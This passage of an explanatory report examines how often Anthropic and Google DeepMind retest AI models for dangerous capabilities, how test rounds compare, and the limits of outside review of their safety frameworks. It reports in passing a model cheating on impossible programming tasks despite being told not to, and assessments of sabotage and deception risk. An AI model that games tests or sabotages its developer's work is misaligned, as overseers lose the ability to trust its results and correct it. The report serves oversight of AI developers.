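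The six-month deadline probably had little effect because Anthropic released new models so often. It also evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so it tested a new model every two to four months from February 2025 until it abandoned the clause a year later. If each round of testing restarted the six-month period, Anthropic never reached the deadline.

But the rounds were not equally thorough. The contents list of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has six entries for biology results, compared with ten for Opus 4, and lacks entries for the human trial and the expert red-teaming. If only a round as thorough as Opus 4's reset the time limit, the next such round was due in November, the month Opus 4.5 came out.

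By February 2026, the critic's condition for a shorter interval had arguably been met. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of the model sabotaging the company's work. Two weeks later, it replaced the six-month clause with regular Risk Reports, which set no date for retesting existing models.

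### Google DeepMind's three-month aim

Google DeepMind hasn't published a comparable review, so outsiders can't tell whether it tested its models after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It has published dangerous-capability test results for some models, but results released with a new model don't show when the previous round took place or whether the company later repeated the tests.

The company made few promises that would have filled this gap. Version 1.0 of its framework did not commit it to publishing results or announcing that a model had reached a warning level, and the company was still considering whom to alert. It aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025, so it may not have applied the three-month interval for most of the first year.

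Even a complete list of test dates might not show whether Google DeepMind met its target, because outsiders don't know when its teams were fine-tuning a particular model. Two rounds of testing five calendar months apart could comply if the team had spent two of those months on other work. Without a record, the company's experience can't help show whether three months is workable, though the lack of a record isn't evidence that it missed the target.

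### New tests of older models

Anthropic sometimes retests an older model to provide a comparison for a new one. For the release of Opus 4.1, it used an updated automated auditor to run 1,160 simulated conversations with each of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. It tested for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with misuse, not dangerous skills, but the exercise shows that including existing models in a new automated round is practical.

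Such comparisons can also uncover mistakes that a developer might otherwise miss. While preparing the August document, Anthropic found that it had misreported some earlier results on evading DNA order screening. It also corrected, from 5 to 19 percent, the rate at which Opus 4 cheated on impossible programming tasks despite being told not to.

One measurement in the same document shows why rounds of testing are hard to compare. In May, Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.4 percent of requests that violated Anthropic's rules. In August, Anthropic reported 97.3 percent for the same model, so the share of harmful responses had risen from about 1.6 to 2.7 percent. But Anthropic had also added topics, replaced some of the requests and tested only in English, whereas the May test used several languages. The difference is therefore weak evidence about whether people had found better ways to misuse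 the model.

Anthropic also reassessed Opus 4 in its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), a trial version of its later Risk Reports. Anthropic argued that the model was too unreliable on very complex tasks to carry out elaborate sabotage undetected, but warned that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant abilities. A new report can improve the reasoning about an old model's risks, but it can't make up for weak elicitation in the tests it relies on.

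In 2026, Anthropic continued to test new models that were not its most capable. It evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 despite judging that the model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview. In July, it also evaluated Claude Opus 5, which it considered no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). These tests cover new releases well, but they are less informative about how much new techniques could improve a stronger model already in use, unless Anthropic reruns the tests on that model with those techniques.

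The August 2026 Risk Report has only about a page on models other than Mythos 5 and "Model 2", and it offers little sign that Anthropic does so regularly. Anthropic could have run such tests without reporting them there, so this is weak evidence that it did not.

Anthropic's records show that it could test models repeatedly and often do more than its policy required, though three-month rounds strained its staff in 2024. Nobody can tell from these records whether an older model gained a dangerous ability between rounds. That would require retesting the model with techniques that had appeared since, and Anthropic has not published a comprehensive retest of this kind under the six-month clause. The lack of a reported alarm could therefore mean either that the interval between tests was short enough or that a model gained a dangerous ability and nobody looked for it.

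Outside review could help, but in 2024 people disagreed about whether anyone could do it. An Anthropic employee knew of no organisation that could then audit the company's compliance. METR replied that its capacity was limited, but that the bigger obstacle was whether companies would share access and information. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, which covers only whether it followed the main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without checking how long ago the company had tested the models the report covers.

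Separate reviewers can examine the reasoning in the Risk Reports themselves and whether the reports contain enough information to assess the risks. They could object to outdated tests of an older model. Anthropic must commission this fuller review only if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.
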